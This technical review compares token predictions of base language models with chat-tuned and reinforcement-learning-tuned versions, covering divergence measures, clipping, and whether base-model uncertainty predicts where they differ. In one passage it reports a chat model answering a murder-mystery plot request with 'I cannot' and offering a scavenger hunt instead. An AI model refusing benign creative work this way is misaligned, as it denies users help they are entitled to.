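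The variety of wording, measured by distinct word sequences, stayed level or rose while the meanings converged, so the chat model expressed much the same content in varied ways. Token-level variety therefore doesn't reliably indicate how varied whole responses are. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also separates the two and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

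The narrowing also appears in single predictions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on questions with a fixed set of answers. Instruction-tuned models often gave their chosen answer a probability close to 1, while base models' probabilities varied more from question to question. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) tested how closely a model can match a target distribution, such as equal probabilities for 100 nouns. In three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, the instruction-tuned version always did worse than its base model.

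### Ordinary text outside a chat

These comparisons all use responses to prompts, so they don't measure the disagreement rate on a news article or a page of a novel. The nearest evidence is about style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' texts in several genres with human writing, along dimensions of style. The base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall, and davinci-002, an old base model from OpenAI, also did well. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions clearly depended on genre. Some of the texts by one instruction-tuned model had nearly identical scores on two of the dimensions.

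Chat training therefore seems to affect writing well beyond conversation. This can happen even if the chat and base models rarely disagree on a given token, because a slight preference for certain constructions, repeated over hundreds of tokens, can change the style of a whole text.

### Does only the style change?

Lin and colleagues list the tokens that shift most often, which favours style words. "However" can occur in hundreds of responses, while a particular name or date occurs in only a few, so style words would fill the lists even if many names and dates had shifted too. The evidence that factual words don't shift comes mainly from annotated examples such as the one about the Chihuahua.

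The lists also leave out the 14.5% of tokens with a base rank of 2 or 3, nearly twice as many as the shifted ones. If the base model gives 1937 a slightly higher probability than 1938 as the year of an event, and the chat model does the reverse, the answer changes but the position counts only as marginal.

Scoring only the chat model's text also misses much of what the base model would have written and the chat model now avoids. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scored text from both models. It compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a version trained on mathematics by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes responses and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each token. Each model wrote its own solutions, and both models then scored all 1.84 million tokens. Their probabilities differed by a factor of more than 2.7 at 8.5% of tokens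 in the tuned model's text and at 7.1% in the base model's. Training had raised the probability of most of these tokens in the tuned model's text and lowered the probability of most of them in the base model's, as one would expect, because each model tends to pick tokens to which it gives a high probability.

Lin and colleagues themselves report a case where a chat model and its base model differ on a fact. Asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name, Mistral-Instruct answered that it had not. The Mistral base model, prompted with a few sample answers, correctly answered that the company had become Meta Platforms. Lin and colleagues suggest that SFT caused the model to lose this knowledge.

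Even a purely stylistic word can determine the content that follows. When a user wanted a twist for a murder mystery, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began "I cannot" and went on to recommend a scavenger hunt. *Nudging* gives an example in which the effect is helpful. In a math problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the question is how many are not. The Llama 2 base model immediately gives the wrong answer, 21. When a smaller chat model supplies the words "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model writes most of the rest, works through the problem step by step, and reaches the correct answer, 17. "So, let's" is a discourse marker by Lin and colleagues' criteria, but here it led the base model to do the calculation.

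## Do models trained to reason differ from their base models in the same way?

Reasoning models, like chat models, agree with their base models at most positions and differ from them most near the start of a response. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes fewer predictions than chat training does. RLVR's changes continue through responses thousands of tokens long and mostly affect ordinary wording and notation, whereas the changes that stand out in chat models are greetings, disclaimers and list openers. Models that learn to reason by imitating another model's solutions differ from their base models much more widely.

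### How many positions change

The most detailed measurements come from *Sparse but Critical*, which compares Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by RLVR, one using the SimpleRL training recipe and the other using DAPO. Each model wrote 32 responses to every problem in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students. The base model got 8% of its answers right, the SimpleRL model 26% and the DAPO model 45%.

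Even so, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 98% of positions in the SimpleRL model's responses and more than 83% in the DAPO model's. The changes were also sparse in Mistral-Small-24B after SimpleRL training and in the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model's answers to graduate-level science questions. They were sparse in Qwen3-8B after DAPO training too, even though it trained for nearly twice as many steps as a 7-billion-parameter model in the same study.

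The researchers also scored saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model from throughout its training on text that the final version had written. Divergence from the base model grew throughout. The 95th and 99th percentiles grew faster than the lower ones, so the additional change was increasingly concentrated in a small share of positions. The set of divergent positions grew more similar to the final set, slowly at first and then quickly near the end. Some of that late increase in similarity is inevitable, because the last saved versions are nearly identical to the final model.

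Counting the positions where the models' top tokens differ gives a similar result. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, without any supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the two models had different top tokens at about 4.0% of positions. The base model generated the text by sampling, but wherever the top tokens differed, the experiment used the tuned model's top token instead. The prefixes therefore contain tokens from both models, whereas *Sparse but Critical* used the tuned model's own responses.

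The 4.0% is close to the result in *The Imitation Game*, where 4.9% of tokens after GRPO training were not the starting model's top choice. Both figures are far below the 22.3% for the Llama 2 chat model. The type of text probably explains part of this gap between reasoning and chat models. Solutions to mathematics problems contain more long stretches of copied expressions and routine calculation than answers to open-ended questions do, and almost any two competent models would predict the same tokens in those stretches.

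Shen and colleagues reported a Gini coefficient of 0.936, which is also consistent with this pattern. This is weaker evidence about training, though, because their reasoning model is much larger than their base model.

### What clipping and the KL penalty do to the spread

SimpleRL and DAPO both build on GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses and a checker scores them. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the advantage is about 1.7 for each correct response and about −0.6 for each incorrect one. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, A. Training then compares the token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote the response:

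r = p_new(token) / p_old(token)

It maximises the average over all tokens of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A )

where clip replaces any r outside the range with the nearest limit. When A is positive, raising r above 1 + ε_high brings no further benefit, so the token stops contributing to the update.

The public DAPO recipe sets ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.28, a change known as clip-higher. The stricter alternative uses 0.2 for both. The upper limit matters most for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012 under the stricter setting and at 0.0128 under clip-higher. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit under either setting, because its probability can rise at most 1.11-fold.

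The limit resets with each batch of responses. If a token's probability rose by exactly the limit every time, it would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to above 0.5 under the stricter setting, and 16 under clip-higher. Clipping therefore slows the rise of unlikely tokens but doesn't prevent it. Updates driven by other tokens can also push a token's probability past the limit.

GRPO typically includes a KL penalty, as RLHF does, but DAPO does not. KL divergence adds up over positions, so every departure from the reference model increases the penalty. With the penalty, a change improves the training objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than it raises the penalty, so small differences in wording that do not affect the answer would tend to disappear.

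*Sparse but Critical* cites clip-higher and the missing penalty as the reasons for DAPO's wider spread of changes. But the two 32-billion-parameter models differ in other ways too, including their training problems. DAPO also drops problems on which the model's responses are all correct or all incorrect. This comparison can't show how much each difference contributes.

The paper isolates the effect of clipping by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice on the same data, once with an upper limit of 0.28 and once with 0.2. The stricter limit changed fewer positions, but the largest divergences were larger, and the average divergence at the start of responses was higher. A likely reason is that the stricter limit produced a model that puts more probability on its top token. At position B in the earlier example, the base model gives three tokens nearly equal probabilities and the tuned model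 gives one of them 0.90, for a JS divergence of 0.19. If the tuned model gave that token 0.998 and split the rest equally between the other two, the divergence would be 0.31.

No experiment in the paper varies the KL penalty alone. But the DAPO model was trained without one and still stayed close to its base model at more than 83% of positions, so RLVR can produce sparse changes without an explicit penalty for moving away from the base model.

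### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

To test whether any fine-tuning would produce such sparse changes, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT, making five passes over 42,000 solutions generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They measured JS divergence on the same AIME problems as for DAPO. The SFT model diverged strongly from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO model did. Its divergence was highest near the start, as with RLVR, but remained elevated throughout the response.

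This comparison keeps the base model and the measurement fixed but changes both the training method and the training text. SFT trains the model to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's phrasing at every token, whereas RLVR gives it no other model's style to copy. The SFT model also wrote the responses used to measure its divergence, and the base model may predict that style poorly. Running SFT on the base model's own correct solutions would help separate the effect of the method from that of the text.

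*The Imitation Game* removes one of these differences by drawing the problems for both methods from the same synthetic dataset. SFT again shifted far more tokens than GRPO, but the training text still differed. SFT used about 114,000 examples, with solutions written by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from logs of a program's intermediate results. GRPO used about 10,000 problems and the model's own attempts at them. Both studies therefore support the conclusion that RLVR changes fewer predictions than SFT on another model's solutions. They don't show that SFT would still change as many predictions if the training text were already likely under the model.

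Changing more tokens did not lead to higher scores. The table shows average scores on four sets of mathematics problems from *The Imitation Game*:

| Starting model | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 54.5 | 63.0 | 64.2 |

GRPO was better in each case, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. On general reasoning tests, GRPO was better for the two Qwen models, but SFT was better by one point for the distilled model.

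The weights show a similar contrast. *Sparse but Critical* compares RLVR and SFT runs with equal amounts of data and equal numbers of training steps, using the ratio

σ = Σ |W_base − W_tuned| / ( Σ |W_base| + Σ |W_tuned| )

where the sums run over all the weights. For Qwen2.5-32B, σ was 0.00143 after RLVR and 0.00347 after SFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 0.00136 and 0.00944, about a sevenfold difference. The paper interprets this as support for the idea that RLVR makes sparse adjustments to the weights. However, σ measures only the total size of the change. A small total could equally come from tiny changes to every weight.

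### Where in the response the changes fall

*Sparse but Critical* links the early peak in divergence to choosing an approach, and the smaller rise near the end to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. Both patterns appear in averages over many responses. In any single response, strong divergences can appear at irregular intervals throughout.

Zhang and colleagues divided each response into ten equal parts and calculated the share of positions where the two models had different top tokens. The share was 6.0% in the first part and 5.1% in the second, fell gradually to 3.1% in the eighth, and rose to 3.8% by the last. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so each part had about 620 tokens, with about 37 disagreements in the first part and 24 in the last. The second half of the response accounts for roughly 42% of all disagreements. The decline is much gentler than in chat models, where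 the average base rank of the chosen token fell sharply within the first few tokens of responses that were typically a few hundred tokens long.

The first token is a special case. In all 1,920 responses, the tuned model's top token was "Alright", the start of its usual opening, "Alright, I have this problem". The base model's top token was "To" in 51.5% of responses and "Assistant" in 42.8%. "Assistant" looks like a continuation of the chat template rather than the start of an answer, so the prompt format probably caused part of the disagreement.

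Openings also became much less varied, as they do after chat training. In 16 responses to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, defined as the first 300 characters, while the tuned model produced 3.2.

Shen and colleagues found a steeper early peak. In each response written by their small base model, they selected the 1% of tokens with the highest cross-entropy. These tokens were most common about 5% of the way through the response, and by 20% their frequency had fallen almost to what an even spread would produce. The paper concludes that the base model fails mainly when it commits to a plan.

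Several features of the experiment could exaggerate this peak. Selecting only the top 1% leaves out the milder disagreements that Zhang and colleagues counted. The difference in model size may matter most when a model has to choose a strategy. The small base model also sometimes repeats itself until it reaches the 16,384-token limit. Both models predict repeated text easily, so when a response is mostly repetition, their disagreements fall within the first few percent of its length.

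### Which words change

In the DAPO model's responses, the tokens at strongly divergent positions include common function words, words associated with reasoning and fragments of equations. Numerals, operators and the structural parts of mathematical expressions dominate at positions with little divergence. *Sparse but Critical* presents these results as word clouds, which show how often each token appears in a group but not how likely a given token is to fall at a divergent position.

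Shen and colleagues made such a comparison for planning words. They used simple rules to sort tokens, counting words such as "first", "therefore", "let", "suppose", "but", "wait" and "if" as planning, and numbers, mathematical symbols, brackets and single-letter variables as execution. Planning words made up 1.89% of the sorted tokens overall and 14.13% of those in the top 1% by cross-entropy, a ratio of about 7.5. The ratio ranged from 3.7 on school mathematics problems to 17 on AIME 2025.

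The rules leave out every token that fits neither group, including most ordinary words. Among the remaining tokens, about 86% of those with the highest disagreement are numbers, symbols and variables, so planning words are a minority at these positions even though they are strongly over-represented. The list of planning words is also crude, since "but" and "if" often have nothing to do with planning a solution. The increase was about as large (8.3 times) when the researchers ranked tokens by the base model's uncertainty alone, so it may reflect where the base model is uncertain more than what reasoning training changes.

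Zhang and colleagues classified the replacements themselves. They took 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts but that the mixture of the two models had solved at least once. The 38 successful responses contained 9,099 replacements that changed the visible text:

| Type of replacement | Share |
|---|---|
| Other words, such as paraphrases | 74.7% |
| To or from LaTeX, the code used for typesetting formulas | 11.8% |
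| First-person pronouns added or removed | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Opening and pause words, such as "Alright" and "Wait" | 2.1% |
| Section headings | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 1.9% |
| The prefix "Re", as in "Re-examining" | 0.5% |

The result is compatible with the finding about planning words, because the largest category here consists mainly of words that Shen and colleagues ignored under their rules. It is also a catch-all category, so it can include words that change the direction of a solution as well as harmless synonyms. The 38 responses are a small and unusual sample, but the shares differed by no more than half a percentage point between problems the tuned model could solve alone and problems it could not.

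The replacements are varied. The full set of 1,920 responses contains roughly 480,000 of them, with 83,710 distinct pairs of a base token and a tuned token. The 100 most common pairs account for only 16.9% of the total. Some replacements change layout or style, such as dropping a paragraph break after a full stop (4,009 times) or changing "Perhaps" to "Maybe" (1,309 times).

The change from "So" to "Wait" looks more like a change in reasoning, since a check replaces a conclusion. It happened 872 times, less than 0.2% of all replacements, but "Wait" rose from 0.3 uses per response in the base model's text to 5.7 in the mixed text. Such words are easy to notice, so they can seem to make up most of the difference between the models.

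### Why the word alone does not settle the matter

A list of the words that appear most often at divergent positions can mislead. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" is among the most frequent tokens at strongly divergent positions, largely because it is frequent everywhere. The great majority of its occurrences have low divergence.

Word clouds and lists of frequent tokens show each word's share of the divergent tokens, which depends partly on how common the word is in the text. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 400 divergent positions. If "the" occurs 500 times and 20 of those occurrences are divergent, it makes up 5% of the divergent tokens and may well be the most common word among them, but its 4% rate of divergence is the same as the text's average. If "Wait" occurs 10 times and 8 of those occurrences are divergent, it makes up 2% of the divergent tokens, although it is 20 times as likely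 as "the" to be divergent. To find words that are unusually likely to diverge, researchers need to divide each word's count among the divergent tokens by its count in the whole text, as Shen and colleagues did for planning words as a group.

Training also makes "the" more likely in some sentences and less likely in others. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the tuned model inserted "the" more often than any other token, 18,123 times. "The" was also one of the tokens it removed most often. It replaced "the" with the code that opens a formula 3,781 times and with "we" 2,676 times.

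Other kinds of token also changed in both directions. In the 38 successful responses, the tuned model moved text into LaTeX 607 times and out of it 467 times. It changed 2 to 1 in 16 places and 1 to 2 in 10. One problem involves a game in which a player may take either one or four counters from a pile. In one sentence, the base model's top token for the number of counters to take was 2, which the rules do not allow, and the tuned model's was 4. Later in the same sentence, the base model's top token for the number of counters left was also 2, and the tuned model's was 1.

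## Does the base model's uncertainty predict where the models diverge?

The base model's uncertainty is a good predictor of where a tuned model will diverge from it. Divergence is rare where the base model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and much more common where it spreads that probability over several. Researchers can therefore guess where training has changed the predictions without running the tuned model. But some of this relationship would probably appear between any two slightly different models, and existing studies have not measured how much.

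### A cut-off on the base model's top probability

*Nudging* tested the relationship on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. The chat model answered school mathematics problems, and the researchers grouped the token positions in its answers by the probability the base model gave its own top token. The two models disagreed more than 90% of the time where that probability was below 0.1, and less often as it rose. The trend was the same for Gemma 2 and OLMo, and for answers to general-knowledge questions and open-ended instructions.

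The researchers then checked how well a single cut-off would find the shifted positions, where the chat model's top token has a base rank above 3. A cut-off of 0.5 caught over 80% of them, although only 11% of all positions fell below it. The 80% is the rule's recall, the share of shifted positions that it finds. Its precision is the share of flagged positions that really are shifted, and this also depends on how common shifted positions are:

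precision = recall × share shifted / share flagged

The paper doesn't give the overall share of shifted positions for this experiment, so the table uses three assumed values. All three calculations assume a 1,000-token text, 110 tokens flagged by the rule, and a recall of exactly 80%.

| Assumed share shifted | Shifted tokens | Caught | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 24 | 22% | 6 |
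| 5% | 50 | 40 | 36% | 10 |
| 7% | 70 | 56 | 51% | 14 |

Lin and colleagues found that 5–8% of positions were shifted in chat models' answers to varied instructions, and the share may be lower in mathematics. About half or more of the flagged positions are therefore probably false alarms. Whatever the share, a flagged position is about seven times as likely to be shifted as an average one (0.80 / 0.11). The rule is more reliable for identifying unshifted positions, since only about 1% of the 890 unflagged positions are shifted.

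The same probability cut-off can flag very different shares of text in different model families. *Nudging* also generated text by letting a small chat model supply a word whenever the base model's top probability fell below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.4 for both families, the chat model supplied 15.7% of the tokens for Llama 2 and 5.5% for Gemma 2 on open-ended instructions.

The paper links its findings to calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often its predictions are correct. When a well-calibrated model gives its top token a probability of 0.1, that token is the next one about 10% of the time. If the base model were well calibrated on the chat model's text, it would disagree with that text at least 90% of the time wherever its top probability was below 0.1. The same would be true of text written by a person. The 90% figure is about what calibration alone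 would produce, so it is weak evidence that chat training specifically affects uncertain positions. A more informative measure would be how far the disagreement rate exceeds the rate that the base model's probabilities imply.

### Ranking positions by uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues ran a more detailed test on Qwen3-4B-Base and the version they had trained from it with GRPO. The base model wrote 16 responses to each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and both models then scored every position. The researchers labelled the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence between the models as high-KL. They tried to find these positions from six features that need only the base model and its text:

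- the entropy of the next-token distribution
- the probability of the top token
- the margin between the top two tokens
- the log-probability of the token that the base model sampled
- the rank of that token
- the relative position in the response

They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a score ranks positions without fixing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen high-KL position gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other position, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of high-KL positions caught against the share of other positions wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off.

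The cut-off in *Nudging* gives one point on such a curve. If 50 of every 1,000 positions (5%) are shifted, the rule correctly flags 40 of them (80%) and wrongly flags 70 of the other 950 (7.4%). Joining that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.86.

Zhang and colleagues obtained these values:

| Predictor | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
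| Entropy | 0.945 | 0.960 |
| Top token's probability | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Margin between the top two tokens | 0.943 | 0.965 |
| Sampled token's log-probability | 0.944 | 0.960 |
| Sampled token's rank | 0.531 | 0.535 |
| Relative position | 0.547 | 0.572 |
| Logistic regression on all six | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Gradient boosting on all six | 0.969 | 0.980 |

The four measures of confidence are almost interchangeable. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, does practically no better than the best of them. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, so it can use combinations of features that a weighted sum misses. It reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 5.5% to 3.1% for AIME 2024 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for AIME 2025. The researchers trained both classifiers on responses to the problems used for reinforcement learning, not on the AIME responses. The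 rank of the sampled token is a poor predictor, probably because the base model usually samples its top token, even where the tuned model's distribution differs.

An AUROC of 0.97 still allows many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of the high-KL positions, the gradient-boosting classifier had a precision of 0.54 for 2024 and 0.62 for 2025. In 1,000 tokens, 100 of them high-KL, it would flag about 167 positions to find 90 at the 2024 precision, and about 145 at the 2025 precision. The other positions are nine times as numerous, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If high-KL positions made up 4% of the total instead of 10% and the 2024 error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 0.31.

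The two models' top tokens differed about 4% of the time when Zhang and colleagues generated text with both. If the rate is similar in the base model's own text, then in most high-KL positions both models prefer the same token but give it different probabilities. The study reports no AUROC for finding where the top tokens differ.

### How the label changes the result

Zhang and colleagues also tried marking every position where the tuned model's top token differed from the token that the base model had sampled. The log-probability of the sampled token then reached an AUROC of 0.993 in both years. This result is nearly circular, because a sampled token with a low log-probability will usually differ from the tuned model's top token even if the two models are identical. Zhang and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on the KL label.

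The prediction almost failed when the researchers labelled divergence differently. They took the base model's responses to 1,324 competition problems from MATH and, for each sampled token, subtracted the base model's log-probability from the tuned model's. They marked the 10% of positions with the lowest differences. The best single feature predicted these positions with an AUROC of only 0.63. When they relabelled the same data by KL divergence, entropy reached 0.95, so the drop came from the label, not the new problems.

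Zhang and colleagues explain that the difference is positive for most tokens, which makes the lowest 10% a noisy category. Another likely reason is that this label depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. At position B in the earlier example, the base model gives X, Y and Z about equal probability, while the tuned model gives Y a clearly higher probability than the others. The log-probability difference is +1.00 if the base model samples Y and −1.95 if it samples X. The base model's entropy and the KL divergence are the same in both cases, but the position could receive the label only in the second. The base model's uncertainty can therefore help to locate a change, but it cannot show whether tuning made a particular token more or less likely.

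### Why position is a weak predictor

Relative position predicts divergence only slightly better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.547 and 0.572. Models diverge most near the start of a response, but the early concentration is mild in this pair of models. In the text that Zhang and colleagues generated with both models, different top tokens were only about twice as common in the first tenth of a response as in the eighth, and half of the disagreements came after the first 40%. Ranking positions from earliest to latest, using the rates for all the tenths, gives an AUROC of about 0.55.

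The AUROC also gives almost no weight to the opening words, because the base model's own responses averaged 3,248 tokens. The tuned model always opens with "Alright", so disagreement at the first position is perfectly predictable, but this barely changes the AUROC.

Position would probably predict divergence better in chat models, whose responses are much shorter and whose divergence falls sharply within the first few tokens. Even there, position may partly be a proxy for uncertainty, because base models are also least certain at the start.

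### Confident predictions that change

Some training methods change confident predictions more often than others. *Sparse but Critical* compared the base model's entropy at positions where the JS divergence was above 0.1 with its entropy at positions where it was below 0.1. Under both SimpleRL and DAPO, most positions below 0.1 had low entropy, but a noticeable minority had high entropy, so the base model can be uncertain where the tuned model differs little from it.

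At the positions above 0.1, SimpleRL's changes were concentrated where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO's were spread over a wide range of entropy and included predictions the base model had been confident about. DAPO's answers to graduate-level science questions showed the same pattern.

The upper clipping limit explains at least part of this contrast. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO produced a larger proportion of low-entropy positions among the divergent ones at a limit of 0.28 than at the stricter limit of 0.2. Under the stricter limit, the changes were concentrated where the base model was uncertain, and the tuned model was more certain at those positions than under the looser limit.

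The paper calculates JS divergence on truncated distributions, which could create false exceptions, but probably not for very confident predictions. If the base model gives token X a probability of 0.98, truncation at a top-p of 0.7 keeps only X. The divergence can then be above zero only if truncation keeps some other token for the tuned model, which requires the tuned model to give X less than 0.7. That is a substantial drop from 0.98. Truncation is more misleading at moderate certainty. If the base model gives two tokens 0.72 and 0.28 and the tuned model gives them 0.68 and 0.32, the truncated divergence is 0.13, above the paper's threshold, although the full distributions are nearly the same.

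The changes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on DeepSeek-R1's solutions were more concentrated than DAPO's at positions where the base model was uncertain. The SFT model was much more certain than the base model at these positions. The researchers caution that the difference from DAPO may be partly because the SFT model's text is harder for the base model to predict.

Zhang and colleagues' AUROC of about 0.95 comes from a single pair of models and may not apply to other training methods. A model trained with DAPO's looser limit would probably have a lower AUROC, because more of its changes fall where the base model is confident.

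### Comparing two rankings

Another test is to rank all positions by entropy and by disagreement, separately, and compare the top of each list. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Shen and colleagues found a high IoU between the base model's entropy and its disagreement with a larger reasoning model, whatever percentage of positions they selected. They conclude that disagreement marks steps where the base model is uncertain, rather than arbitrary mismatches between the models.

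However, they measured disagreement by cross-entropy, which includes the base model's entropy. For two identical models, the two rankings would match perfectly, with an IoU of 1, even though the models never disagree. A high overlap therefore comes partly from the formula. Ranking the positions by KL divergence alone would avoid this problem.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) compared the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy to the 20% with the highest KL divergence from a reference model during fine-tuning. The intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets averaged 0.50 over the training steps and ranged from 0.09 to 0.59. Because the sets are equal in size, an IoU of 0.50 means that two-thirds of each set is also in the other. Two random sets of this size would share only a fifth of their members, for an IoU of 0.11. The paper takes its results as evidence that the two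 measures pick out different tokens, but the average overlap is far greater than chance, and only the lowest is no better than chance. The entropy seems to be that of the model in training, which may differ from the base model's.

An IoU of 0.50 is also closer to Zhang and colleagues' results than it looks. If the entropy scores of high-KL positions and of other positions followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the 10% of positions with the highest entropy include about 69% of the high-KL positions. The IoU would then be about 0.53.

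Shen and colleagues also tested whether disagreement provides information that entropy doesn't. For each solution by the small base model, they averaged the 100 highest token scores and used that average to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The AUROC is the probability that a wrong solution scores higher than a correct one.

| Problems | Base entropy | Cross-entropy with the reasoning model |
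|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition problems | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.817 | 0.851 |

The base model's entropy alone provides most of the power to predict where the models diverge. Adding the reasoning model's probabilities improves the prediction, but the improvement could come from that model's greater size as well as its training.

### How much of the relationship is built in?

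Even an arbitrary change to a model would affect its uncertain predictions most. To reverse the ranking of two tokens with probabilities p₁ and p₂, training must change the difference between their scores by more than log(p₁/p₂). That threshold is about 0.20 if the base model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and about 4.6 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

KL divergence has a similar bias. When the scores change only slightly,

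KL ≈ ½ Σ b(v) [d(v) − d̄]²

where d(v) is the change in the score of token v and d̄ is the average change, weighted by the base model's probabilities b(v). If one token has nearly all the probability, d̄ is almost equal to that token's own change, and the other tokens have too little weight to matter. The divergence is then small even if some scores have moved a long way.

Consider a change of 1 in the score difference, against the base model's preferred token:

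| Base model's probabilities | Tuned model's probabilities | Same top token | KL(tuned‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.31, 0.69 | no | 0.117 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.03 | yes | 0.010 |

The same change in scores produces about 12 times more divergence where the base model is uncertain than where it is confident, and it changes the top token only where the model is uncertain. Uncertainty would therefore predict divergence well even if training changed the scores at random by similar amounts everywhere.

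The definition of a shifted position strengthens the effect. If the base model's top token has a probability of 0.97, the fourth-ranked token can have at most 0.01, because the second, third and fourth share the remaining 0.03. The tuned model would have to change the difference between the top and fourth tokens' scores by at least 4.6 to make the fourth its first choice. If the top token has a probability of 0.30, the fourth can have as much as 0.23, and a change of about 0.25 may be enough.

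AUROC can also be high even if divergence doesn't rise steadily with uncertainty. Suppose the base model is nearly certain at 80% of positions, and none of these are high-KL. Half of the remaining 20% are high-KL, and the degree of uncertainty doesn't affect which ones. Ranking positions by uncertainty would still give an AUROC of 0.94, almost the same as Zhang and colleagues measured for entropy. Much of the predictive success could therefore come from separating nearly certain tokens, such as the next digit of a copied number, from the rest.

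### What two base models would show

One way to measure the built-in part is to compare two models that differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. *Nudging*, Zhang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and *Sparse but Critical* report no such comparison as a baseline for their uncertainty results. The closest evidence comes from models trained from scratch with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training.

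Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared open base models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 410 million parameters, that were trained with different random seeds. They calculated the KL divergence between seeds at 4,662 tokens of English text and grouped the tokens by surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that a fully trained model gives to the token that comes next. By the end of training, the divergence was low on tokens with very low surprisal. Above 1 bit (a probability below 0.5), it was roughly the same in every group, including tokens with a surprisal of more than 8 bits.

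Base models thus also agree with each other most where the text is predictable, as the objection implies. The roughly constant divergence above 1 bit resembles the 80/20 example, in which a split between predictable and unpredictable positions is enough for a high AUROC. But surprisal is an imperfect substitute for entropy because it depends on which word came next. A model that confidently expects the wrong word has low entropy and high surprisal.

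The kinds of word involved suggest that fine-tuning does more than enlarge the differences between seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues found that seeds diverged more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but chat training most often shifts greetings, list openers and words such as "However". This is only suggestive, because one study grouped all the tokens in ordinary text by type and the other listed the most frequently shifted tokens in chat responses.

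The differences between seeds are large enough to matter. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated KL divergence from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts. The divergence between seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia was around 0.1 bits per byte. Across 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the median was 0.40. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, gave a median of 0.44 when the weights were reduced to 8 bits. So quantization, which teaches a model nothing, can change its probabilities about as much as typical fine-tuning does. However, the three figures come from different sets of models, and they are averages over whole texts, so they don't show whether the changes fall at uncertain positions.

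Whether uncertainty leads to disagreement can also depend on the measure. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained groups of five small networks to fill in hidden tokens, some groups on English text and others on plant DNA. The models in each group were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, the maximum entropy is 12 bits. The text models averaged less than 2 bits, while the DNA models averaged about 9 or more than 11, depending on how the researchers split the sequences into tokens.

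On the full distributions, the DNA models appeared to agree about as well as the text models did, because each DNA model gave every token roughly equal probability. When Rochkoulets and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens, the DNA models disagreed more, while the text models' agreement barely changed. High entropy therefore makes the choice of leading tokens unstable, but it doesn't guarantee a large divergence between full distributions. By this logic, top-token agreement and truncated divergences are the measures most likely to overstate the link between uncertainty and fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' KL label avoids truncation but still has the bias described above.

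A direct test would repeat Zhang and colleagues' procedure with two seeds of the same base model. Both would score the same text, and the entropy of one seed would be used to predict which positions are in the top 10% by KL divergence between them. An AUROC near 0.95 would mean that we can learn little about fine-tuning in particular from the original result.

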